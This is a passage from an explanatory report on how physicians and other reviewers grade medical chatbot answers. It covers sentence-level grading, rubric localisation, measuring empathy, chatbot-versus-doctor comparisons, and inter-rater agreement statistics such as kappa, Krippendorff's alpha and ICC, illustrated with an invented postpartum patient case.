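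Long answers often contain both good and bad sentences, and a single grade can't show which is which. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians agree more when they grade one sentence at a time. The study used 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app, with three answers to each, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

Six physicians, hired through a freelancing website and paid $25 an hour, graded the answers. Three graded the answers to half of the questions and three graded the rest, so each physician had 150 answers. They alternated between rating whole answers and rating individual sentences. For a whole answer, they rated on five-point scales whether it was correct, was relevant, and communicated risks. In the sentence format, they gave the same three ratings to up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer.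 They had a detailed manual for each format.

Bologna and colleagues then reduced the five-point scale to three points. They calculated agreement between physicians on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For sentence ratings, they calculated it twice, once on the ratings themselves and once after combining them into a rating for the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risks if any sentence addressed risks.

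| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement by sentence (two calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A physician can check a sentence such as "ringworm is a fungal infection" without reading anything else, which probably explains the better agreement on correctness. The sentences also contained few errors, with sentence-level correctness scores of 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviewers who marked everything as correct would have agreed very often, so the study provides less evidence about whether reviewers would agree on which sentences are wrong.

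The relevance of a sentence depends on the rest of the answer. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and Llama's reply went on to describe symptoms and treatment. A grader can more easily judge whether a sentence about treatment is a digression or a helpful extra when it appears in a whole answer that has already explained the cause.

Physicians' agreement on how well answers communicated risks was low in both formats. To rate this, a reviewer has to decide which risks the answer should have mentioned, and physicians may decide differently. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a checklist of risks might help. When the physicians rated six answers a second time, their risk ratings for whole answers matched their earlier ones only 47.2% of the time, compared with 97.2% for correctness.

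The grading format also changed how the physicians' answers compared with the models'. When reviewers graded whole answers, the physicians' scored 0.78 for correctness, below GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93), but when they graded sentence by sentence, the physicians' scored highest. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers mistook length for correctness. Reviewers may also have marked short answers down for omissions. If either explanation is right, the correctness ratings partly measured length or completeness.

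Grading a whole answer took 239.3 seconds on average, and grading it by sentence took 459.8. If three reviewers at $130 an hour each graded 1,000 answers, whole-answer grading would cost about $26,000 and sentence grading about $50,000. Grading only three sentences per answer took about as long as grading the whole answer. Ratings from three sentences correlated strongly (above 0.8) with ratings from six, but some correlation was inevitable because the three sentences were among the six.

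Marking three sentences may be good enough to estimate a model's average correctness, but it is a poor way to approve individual answers for patients or for training. If one sentence in a seven-sentence answer gives a dangerous dose, a reviewer who marks three at random will miss it four times out of seven. Even marking every sentence would not catch the problem with the draft to the invented patient, because all the medical statements in that draft are true.

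CQA-Eval covered only general medical questions and two models that are now old. The researchers could not fully verify the credentials of the six physicians, some of whom specialised in fields such as radiology and pathology. The difference between correctness and relevance is large enough to take seriously, but other panels might get different figures.

### What the reviewer cannot see

Omissions are hard to catch in every format, because reviewers have to notice something that isn't there. With a rubric, that task falls to the person who writes it. If that person overlooks the invented woman's remark, the rubric will have no criterion about suicide, and an answer that ignores the risk can score 100%.

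Reviewers also don't know whether the woman has had an ulcer, is breastfeeding, or already has a plan to end her life. One reviewer may picture a healthy, tired mother and another a patient with severe depression, and their harm ratings will differ even if their medical knowledge is the same. A good answer can ask for the missing facts or explain what to do in each case, as the draft does when it tells people with a past ulcer to speak to their doctor first. Reviewers can grade how well the answer handles the uncertainty, but they can't tell whether the advice was right for the woman.

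The right answer may also depend on where the patient lives. To measure this, Hisada and colleagues compared two Japanese versions of the same HealthBench rubrics, one that a language model had translated and one that physicians had adapted to Japan's drugs, guidelines, insurance and emergency services. An automated grader applied both versions to the same answers from 18 models, in the 44 cases where the conversation was identical in both versions.

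The verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria that were worded differently in the two versions. Some of these changes were noise, since 7.3% of the grader's verdicts changed when it marked unchanged criteria a second time, and some came from better wording or corrected mistakes. Among criteria that physicians had changed specifically to fit Japan, 25.5% of verdicts changed.

One conversation about sudden chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the patient to call a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the 54 answers did so. The adapted rubric used Japan's number, 119, instead, and 48 of the 54 answers met that criterion. The same answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one.

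These errors had little effect on the overall results. With the adapted version, average scores rose by only 0.027 and the models' ranking barely changed. The translation might therefore have been good enough for choosing the best model. Training on it would be riskier, because it would reward a model for giving patients in Japan a foreign emergency number.

Adapting a rubric takes much less work than writing a new one. The Japanese team allotted one hour of physician time per conversation. A language model drafted the changes, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

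A correctly approved answer can also become a bad training example when guidelines change. The Japanese criteria reflect blood pressure guidelines from 2025 and a vaccination policy for the 2026 financial year, and both will eventually be out of date. Recording the date of each approval and the guideline behind it would let developers find the affected answers when the advice changes.

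## Can empathy be graded from text?

People use the word "empathy" for a speaker's ability to understand or share another person's feelings, for features of a text such as naming a feeling or asking about it, and for the effect of making someone feel understood. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on AI in health care often leaves the meaning of "empathic" unclear.

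A reviewer who reads a transcript sees only the wording and has to guess what the writer felt. A tired doctor may care a great deal and still write two curt lines. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, use the term "silent empathy" for empathy that people feel but fail to express. A language model can write sympathetic sentences whether or not it feels anything.

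How empathic a reply seems also depends on who the reader believes wrote it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies, with 6,282 participants in all, in which people found identical AI-written replies more empathic when they believed a human had written them. Because the wording was the same, a reviewer grading only the text could not have detected this difference.

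### Four sets of questions

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares four frameworks for grading supportive conversations, each with its own questions, rating scale and set of conversations.

| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Examples of what reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Online workers discuss a situation that fits a given emotion | 3, scored 1 to 5 | Whether the replies show an understanding of the person's feelings; whether they are easy to understand |
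| EPITOME | Posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit | 3, scored none, weak or strong | "Does the response make an attempt to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings?" |
| Perceived Empathy | Someone describes a personal difficulty and gets one written reply | 9, scored 1 to 7 | Whether the reply would make the person feel understood, or cared for; how much practical support it gives |
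| Lend an Ear | People spend four minutes supporting a simulated partner who has trouble at work | 6, scored 1 to 5 | How far the supporter asks questions, gives unsolicited advice, or dismisses the partner's emotions |

Most of the Lend an Ear questions are about things a reader can point to in the text. Perceived Empathy is mainly about the effect on the recipient, so a reviewer has to imagine how a stranger would feel. It also has a question about how much effort the responder put in, which makes little sense for a chatbot that can write 200 words in seconds. Only Lend an Ear has questions about faults.

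### What the experts agreed on

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each collection, 200 in all. Three communication experts graded every conversation. Two were senior professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three are co-authors of the study. The experts worked independently after reading a brief overview. The frameworks have 21 questions in total, so each expert gave 1,050 ratings, or 3,150 among the three.

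The table shows agreement on seven of the questions, again with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Large differences between ratings lower the score more than small ones. The first column of figures gives the median for the three pairs of experts. The other two columns compare the experts' median score with ratings from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

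| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical support (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores experiences and feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Asks questions and encourages elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel cared for (Perceived Empathy) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
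| Dismisses emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates an understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed best on visible behaviour, such as asking a question or giving advice, which a reader can point to in the text. Agreement was only 0.29 on whether a reply communicates an understanding, because the reader has to infer what the writer grasped. Two of the experts agreed fairly well on this question (0.62), but the third agreed little with either of them (0.26 and 0.29). In a panel of three, one expert who grades differently can make a question seem impossible to grade consistently.

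Kumar and colleagues expect that experts would agree more after proper training, which these three did not have. But the three were communication scholars reading conversations between strangers, and psychiatrists grading advice to patients might agree less. The agreement figures for single questions come from the 2025 preprint. The journal version, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), has the same number of annotations and the same overall conclusion.

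### Many scores, one impression

The experts also agreed moderately well on how a reply would make someone feel, with agreement of 0.60 for "understood" and 0.65 for "validated". But their answers to these questions overlapped so much that each question added little new information.

Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor, which is based on how well the scores for one question can be predicted from the scores for the others:

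variance inflation factor = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions explain. A factor of 10 means the other questions explain 90% of that variation. Eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions had factors above 10, and so did all three in Empathetic Dialogues, including the one about whether the replies were easy to understand.

Some overlap is natural, since a reply that makes people feel accepted will often make them feel validated too. The overlap could also come from reviewers forming a general impression and repeating it under every heading. Either way, a developer who averages separate scores for "understood", "validated", "affirmed", "accepted" and "seen" is counting much the same thing five times. Adding a single score for asking questions would hardly change that average.

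### The person who asked for support

The people who described their difficulties for the Perceived Empathy collection also rated the replies they received. Kumar and colleagues could compare these ratings with the experts' on six of the nine questions. The experts' median agreement with the recipients was 0.11, barely better than chance. The experts had agreed far more closely with one another about how the replies would make people feel, so agreement within a panel does not show that it has judged a reply's effect correctly.

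The crowd workers came closer, at 0.33. Kumar and colleagues warn that generous scoring may explain this. People who have just received help may rate it highly out of politeness, and crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

Crowd workers also missed dismissiveness that the experts noticed. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone has. Four crowd workers interpreted it in four different ways, and only one agreed with the experts.

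Gemini's median agreement with the experts across all 21 questions was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the crowd (the preprint's discussion gives 0.20, but its table supports 0.33). The experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58, but comparing this with Gemini's 0.60 favors the model. Gemini was compared with the median of three experts' scores, which tends to follow whichever two experts agree and is therefore a steadier target than any one expert's score. Gemini had also seen three examples with expert scores for each collection.

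Its weakest result was on dismissing emotions, at 0.17. That figure comes from only 50 conversations, but a developer would still be taking a risk by relying on a model to catch dismissals like the cheerful last line of the draft to the invented patient.

### The 2023 forum study

Much of the belief that chatbots are more empathic than doctors goes back to *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The study used 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers put the same questions to the chatbot, then running on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared the physician's and the chatbot's answers to each question without knowing who had written them.

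The reviewers preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated the quality of 78.5% of the chatbot's answers as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. On a five-point scale, the average empathy score was 3.65 for the chatbot and 2.15 for the physicians.

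The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. To check whether length mattered, Ayers and colleagues looked only at longer physician answers. Preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4% when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and to 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. But that quarter began at about 62 words, so most of the comparisons were probably still uneven in length. Length seems to explain part of the chatbot's lead, but the check doesn't show how much would remain between answers of equal length.

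The setting also favoured the chatbot. The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers on a public forum, with no medical records or earlier relationship to draw on. Their short replies are weak evidence of how they would write to their own patients. The reviewers were co-authors, the rating scales had not been validated beforehand, and no patients took part.

A general preference can hide a difference in content. In one exchange, someone had hit their head while running and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed the warning signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The reviewers rated this answer higher than the chatbot's for quality (4.67 against 4.33) but much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all three preferred the chatbot's answer.

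Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, gave 65 of the same exchanges to 1,454 American adults and asked them to imagine being the patient. The chatbot still scored higher, but by 0.65 points (3.25 against 2.60) instead of 1.5. Each person read only one answer, whereas the professionals in 2023 saw a short and a long answer side by side. That comparison may have exaggerated the difference.

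Ruben and colleagues also varied who readers thought had written the answers. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy when readers thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. For the physicians' answers, the averages were 2.58 and 2.33. Under either label, the chatbot's answers scored about one point higher than the physicians', a larger difference than the label made.

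Research assistants who did not know whether a physician or the chatbot had written each answer then looked for specific features. They found more validation, reassurance and collaborative language in the chatbot's answers. The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed, with physicians scoring 2.42 out of 3 and the chatbot 1.11. Groups of these features explained 62% of the variation in empathy scores for physicians' answers but only 22% for the chatbot's, so a checklist of phrases would be a poor guide to which chatbot answers people find empathic.

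Chatbots' sympathy may also follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics, such as validating feelings and paraphrasing, and argue that language models have learned a well-liked template for combining them. A reviewer may find the template warm in a single answer, but that rating can't show whether a patient would still find it warm after getting it in every reply.

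### Later comparisons

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies and pooled 13 of them. ChatGPT scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than clinicians for empathy (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). From this, they estimate a 73% chance that a ChatGPT reply will seem more empathic than a clinician's.

Results varied widely around the average. ChatGPT scored 0.99 standard deviations below dermatologists in one study and 2.08 above hospital staff who answer complaints in another. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, its full-length answers scored higher than the clinicians', but its brief answers had no statistically significant lead. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies. Fourteen studies used unvalidated measures of empathy,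 most often a single question.

A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies and found a similar lead of 1.02 standard deviations (0.44 to 1.60). This only weakly confirms the first review's result because both reviews draw on some of the same research, including the 2023 forum study.

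Howcroft and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they conclude that text chatbots are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. This is because an average score can be good even if one reply is dangerous, and none of the raters in the 15 studies was the person who had asked for help.

Editing by a clinician may matter more than who wrote the first draft. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They gave an empathy score of 4 or more to an estimated 43.0% of texts by physicians alone, 42.1% by AI alone, and 85.2% of AI drafts that physicians had revised. The study used invented scenarios at one hospital, but the result is encouraging for loops in which specialists correct drafts instead of only scoring them.

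### When patients do the rating

Patients and clinicians often prefer the same answers but score them differently. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people with current or past cancer to rate the empathy of replies to questions from r/AskDocs. On average, they gave 2.01 out of 5 to physicians' replies and 3.35 to those from an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Three physicians had earlier given the same replies 2.24 and 3.51.

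A later Claude model with extra instructions scored 4.11, but those instructions gave it an advantage over the forum physicians. According to the study's supplement, the raters' instructions defined empathy as the ability to share someone's feelings and to represent their perspective. Claude's prompt included almost the same definitions and asked for a reply high in both. The physicians had no such guidance. Claude's replies also averaged 187 words despite a limit of 100, while the physicians' averaged 100. The raters were mostly white men over 65 with high incomes, and they judged replies to other people's questions.

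In other studies, sometimes specialists and sometimes patients more clearly favoured ChatGPT. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study of questions about lupus in which rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's Chinese answers as clearly more empathic than their colleagues' answers, while patients saw no significant difference. For the English answers, only patients saw a significant lead for ChatGPT. In a study of thyroid surgery, both groups favoured ChatGPT, but the evidence for its lead was stronger among patients.

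Patients do not always favour a chatbot's replies over a physician's. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel gave physicians and a chatbot the same median empathy score of 4 for educational messages about cancer, though the physicians received slightly more high scores. For messages about medical decisions, the panel rated 49% of the chatbot's replies no better than slightly trustworthy, compared with 7% of the physicians'.

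These differences may arise because the groups mean different things by empathy. Ruben and colleagues cite research in which lay people tended to define it by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience. A clinician's score can't simply be adjusted up or down to predict a patient's.

### Two replies to the invented patient

One invented reply to the woman who takes sertraline is warm but evasive:

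"I'm so sorry you're in pain. The first weeks with a newborn are exhausting, and it makes complete sense that you feel worn down. You're doing an amazing job, and your baby is lucky to have you. Be gentle with yourself, and check with your pharmacist about the ibuprofen."

The other is plain but attentive:

"You wrote that your baby would be better off without you. Are you having thoughts of ending your life? If you are, or you aren't sure, call emergency services or a crisis line now and ask someone to stay with you. If not, call your doctor or midwife today and tell them what you wrote here. Ask about the ibuprofen too, because taking it with sertraline raises the risk of bleeding."

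The scores below are one plausible reading.

| Question | Warm reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses warmth or concern (EPITOME, 0 to 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Explores her feelings (EPITOME, 0 to 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Dismisses her emotions (Lend an Ear, 1 to 5, high is bad) | 4 | 1 |
| Gives unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear, 1 to 5, high is bad) | 2 | 5 |
| Gives practical support (Perceived Empathy, 1 to 7) | 2 | 6 |

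A reviewer with a single box for "empathy or bedside manner" would probably favour the warm reply because it includes an apology, validation and praise. But it responds to a guess that she is tired and contradicts what she wrote, which may make her think the subject is unwelcome. Some reviewers would find the line about her lucky baby reassuring and give the reply a low score for dismissal, which would hide the problem.

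A framework that suits one setting can mislead in another, as the score for unsolicited advice shows. Someone complaining about work may not want instructions. This woman did not ask where to get help, but a reply that left out that advice would be dangerous.

The warm reply scores −7 out of 23, or −30%, on the four-item rubric used earlier for this case, because it meets only the negative criterion, the cheerful comment about the baby. The plain reply scores 100%. A reviewer could make the plain reply kinder by adding "I'm glad you told me" at the start, but would need to rewrite the warm one.

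## How is agreement between reviewers measured, and how high is it?

One clinician might approve the warm reply to the invented patient and another might reject it. If reviewers often disagree like this, an answer's grade depends on who reads it. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which reviewers give the same answers the same grades when working independently. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the same set of grades can score high on one measure and low on another.

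### Two reviewers and 100 answers

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 answers and approve or reject each one. They both approve 70, both reject 10, and disagree on the other 20, each approving 10 that the other rejects. Percentage agreement is the share of answers they grade the same way, here 80%. It doesn't correct for chance, so it includes agreement that could occur even if both reviewers graded without reading the answers.

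Kappa coefficients do make that allowance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The versions of kappa differ in what they count as chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain this in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* by imagining that each reviewer tosses a coin.

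For Randolph's kappa, the coin is fair. Two fair coins match half the time, so chance agreement on a yes-or-no grade is always 0.50:

Randolph's kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

For Cohen's kappa, each reviewer's coin lands on "approve" as often as that reviewer really approved. Both reviewers approved 80 of the 100 answers. Their coins would both land on "approve" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both on "reject" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68:

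Cohen's kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Both versions of kappa can mislead. Cohen's kappa is calculated as if reviewers would approve just as many answers without reading them, so it is too low if most of the answers really are good. Randolph's kappa is too high if reviewers do approve nearly everything out of habit.

Cohen's kappa can also, oddly, be higher when one reviewer is clearly stricter than the other. If all 20 splits went the same way, so that one reviewer approved 90 answers and the other 70, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.41. Reviewers with different approval rates match less often by chance, so the same 80% agreement gives a higher kappa.

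A sample of 100 answers also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.375 runs from about 0.15 to 0.60.

### What a high approval rate hides

Percentage agreement and Randolph's kappa stay the same however the agreed answers divide between approvals and rejections, but Cohen's kappa changes a great deal with that division. In each row below, each reviewer again approves half of the answers they disagree on.

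| Both approve | Both reject | Split | Agreement | Randolph's kappa | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the last row, the reviewers agree on 80% of the answers but never on a rejection, so they have shown no shared ability to catch bad answers. Artstein gives a more extreme example, in which two people search a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for a feature that makes up about 1% of it. If each marks 200 items and none of them overlap, they still agree on 98% of the text.

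The same effect appears in the real grades that Philipp and colleagues collected from ten physicians, though here it came from a high rejection rate rather than a high approval rate. Pairs of physicians agreed 89.1% of the time on answers from the small model Gemma 3 4B, most of which were wrong, and 82.9% of the time on answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Cohen's kappa, however, was lower for the small model (0.618) than for the larger one (0.656).

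Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by reporting agreement on approvals and rejections separately. In the worked example, each reviewer approved 80 answers and 70 of those approvals matched, so agreement on approvals is 87.5%. Each reviewer rejected 20 answers and 10 of those rejections matched, so agreement on rejections is 50%. The rejection figure is more useful to a developer who wants to keep unsafe answers out of training data.

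### Scores and larger panels

With three or more reviewers, even percentage agreement is ambiguous. Researchers usually average it over all pairs of reviewers, but they could also count only the answers on which everyone agrees. If three reviewers give yes-or-no grades and pairs agree on an average of 80% of answers, all three agree on only 70%.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, allows for missing grades, and can take account of how far apart two scores are. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

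alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use squared distances, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. To calculate the agreement expected by chance, alpha pools all the reviewers' grades and adds a small correction for sample size. Alpha is 0.378 in the worked example. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study had an average agreement of 84.1%, and the same grades gave a Randolph's kappa of 0.682, a Cohen's kappa of 0.612 and an alpha of 0.598.

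The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is common for five-point scales. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers ÷ (variation between answers + variation due to reviewers and error)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) needs no separate correction for chance, because reviewers who scored at random would produce no consistent differences between answers and their ICC would be close to 0. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, report an ICC of 0.269 for single psychiatrists grading answers about mental health. About 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores was only 0.147.

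An ICC compares reviewers' errors with the differences between answers, so it falls when the answers are very similar. Kappa and alpha do too. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of advice for women who have recently given birth, the ICC was poor for correctness and safety, perhaps because nearly all the answers to standard questions scored high. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which four raters judged, among other things, how far chatbots recognised that a user was becoming delusional. Alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour changed over time, but nominally below zero for four models whose behaviour hardly changed, even though those four were among the models on which the raters agreed most.

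A coefficient of 0.60 from one study can't be ranked above a 0.40 from another unless both studies used the same coefficient on a similar mix of answers. Researchers' verbal labels for coefficients don't help much either. On the scale that Jafari and colleagues use, an ICC of 0.62 is "good", while an alpha of 0.62 is too low to support conclusions.

### Reported levels of agreement

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 model answers about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which the company called "fair" agreement. Those rates correspond to a Randolph's kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. Cohen's kappa also depends on the approval rate, which the announcement does not include. It would be 0.42 to 0.54 if clinicians approved half the answers, but 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved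 80%. OpenAI tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so clinicians might agree more often about routine ones.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time on whether a HealthBench answer met a criterion. This is hard to reconcile with the 22.5% of grading decisions on which they split, which implies that the average pair agreed at least 77.5% of the time. The lower range probably comes from macro F1, which averages agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met" with equal weight. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the test's themes. In the worked example, it would be 0.69, the average of 87.5% and 50%.

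The physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time, and their raw agreement was 77.5%. About 94% of the decisions had exactly two graders. Treating every decision as if it had two gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.36, close to the value in the worked example. It also implies that when one physician marked a criterion as not met, a second would have agreed only about half the time, so the physicians were less consistent about which answers fall short than the raw agreement suggests.

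Some panels agree much more closely, even on mental health topics such as suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated the safety of chatbots' replies in 90 simulated conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five reviewers graded answers about diabetic kidney disease, and their agreement on safety was 0.854 on Fleiss' kappa. This version of kappa is for larger panels and, like alpha, assumes that all reviewers approve answers at the same rate.

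Agreement can also be very low, even among experienced specialists. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians, each with more than ten years' experience, graded the answers, with three rating each one. For overall quality, the single-reviewer ICC was 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for the clinicians' answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

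### Agreement in ordinary clinical work

Doctors also disagree when they diagnose patients, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* gives several examples. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. When they saw atypia cases a second time, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Radiologists disagree in roughly 30% to 40% of readings.

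The biopsy figure is almost the same as OpenAI's but represents better agreement, because the pathologists chose among four categories, which makes chance matches rarer. By Randolph's method, 75.3% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.67 with four categories and 0.51 with two.

Psychiatric diagnosis is a closer comparison. Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, its manual of mental disorders, researchers tested in field trials whether patients would get the same diagnosis from a second assessment. Across 23 diagnoses, kappa ranged from "very good" (0.60 to 0.79) to "unacceptable" (below 0.20). It was 0.28 for major depression, even though clinicians had a written list of criteria for it.

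HealthBench's rough kappa of 0.36 falls within that range, so physicians who grade chatbots are not unusually inconsistent. The comparison is inexact because the tasks differ. Reviewers all see the same chatbot answer, whereas a patient may describe symptoms differently at a second interview. But reviewers can't ask the patient another question, as a psychiatrist can.

Ordinary disagreement between doctors also does not justify using disputed grades in training. A doctor who is unsure about a biopsy can order another test or ask a colleague, and a patient with the wrong diagnosis may come back. But an answer that one reviewer approved and another would have rejected is not checked again unless the developer arranges it.

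### Averaging several reviewers

A developer can get steadier scores from inconsistent reviewers by averaging them. If one reviewer's scores have reliability r, such as a single-reviewer ICC, the average of k reviewers has reliability:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging several reviewers' scores improves reliability because random errors partly cancel while the real differences between answers remain. At r = 0.269, real differences make up 26.9% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores and error makes up 73.1%. Averaging three reviewers cuts the error to a third, from 73.1 to 24.4. Real differences are then 26.9 out of a total of 51.3, which raises reliability to 0.525. Five reviewers bring it to 0.65, and it takes eleven to reach 0.80, a common standard for good reliability.

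The table shows the formula's results for other studies, including *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, which is about recovery from back surgery.

| Quality graded | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, diabetic kidney disease | 0.647 | 0.846 | 3 |
| Empathy, diabetic kidney disease | 0.552 | 0.787 | 4 |
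| Mental health answers, all qualities | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |
| Patient safety, back surgery | 0.246 | 0.494 | 13 |
| Overall quality, chatbot's diabetes advice | 0.154 | 0.354 | 22 |
| Overall quality, clinicians' diabetes advice | 0.045 | 0.125 | 85 |

Few studies come close to the larger numbers of reviewers, since most of the panels that Yang and colleagues counted had five or fewer. At the pay and pace assumed earlier, eleven reviewers would cost about $95,000 for 1,000 answers, compared with $26,000 for three. That may be worth paying for a small set of answers that the developer uses to judge every later version of the model, but hardly for a whole training set.

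Published ICCs can also mislead readers who don't notice whether a value describes one reviewer or an average of several. Vollmer and colleagues reported ICCs of 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity for their three reviewers of answers about mouth cancer, both for the average of the three. Applying the formula in reverse gives single-reviewer values of about 0.89 and 0.48. Reliability is still excellent for accuracy, but for clarity it is lower than the single-reviewer value for empathy in the kidney disease study.

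The formula assumes that differences between reviewers are random, so one reviewer's error is as likely to be too high as too low and doesn't help predict another's. Errors from tiredness and careless reading may come close to meeting this assumption, but errors from a shared blind spot don't. If every reviewer overlooks the invented woman's remark about her baby, the average of eleven reviewers' scores will be very reliable but too high.

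Averaging also fails when reviewers hold different standards. Suppose six reviewers grade the draft on its drug advice and give it 5 out of 5, while five grade it on the missed suicide risk and give it 1. The average is about 3.2, which suggests a mediocre answer, though no reviewer thinks it is one. Adding reviewers from the same two camps would make the average more stable without making it more meaningful. Jafari and colleagues found consistent differences of this kind between their psychiatrists, so even eleven reviewers might not give a developer scores worth training on.

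## Why do reviewers disagree, and what can be done about it?

Reviewers may grade the same answer differently because one of them missed something, they read a criterion differently, they imagined different patients, or they disagree about what a chatbot should do. The right remedy depends on the cause, which can't be identified from the grades alone. Two studies have looked for causes, and their results seem to conflict. One found that reviewers' personal outlooks mattered a great deal, while the other found that it made almost no difference who the reviewer was.

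### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

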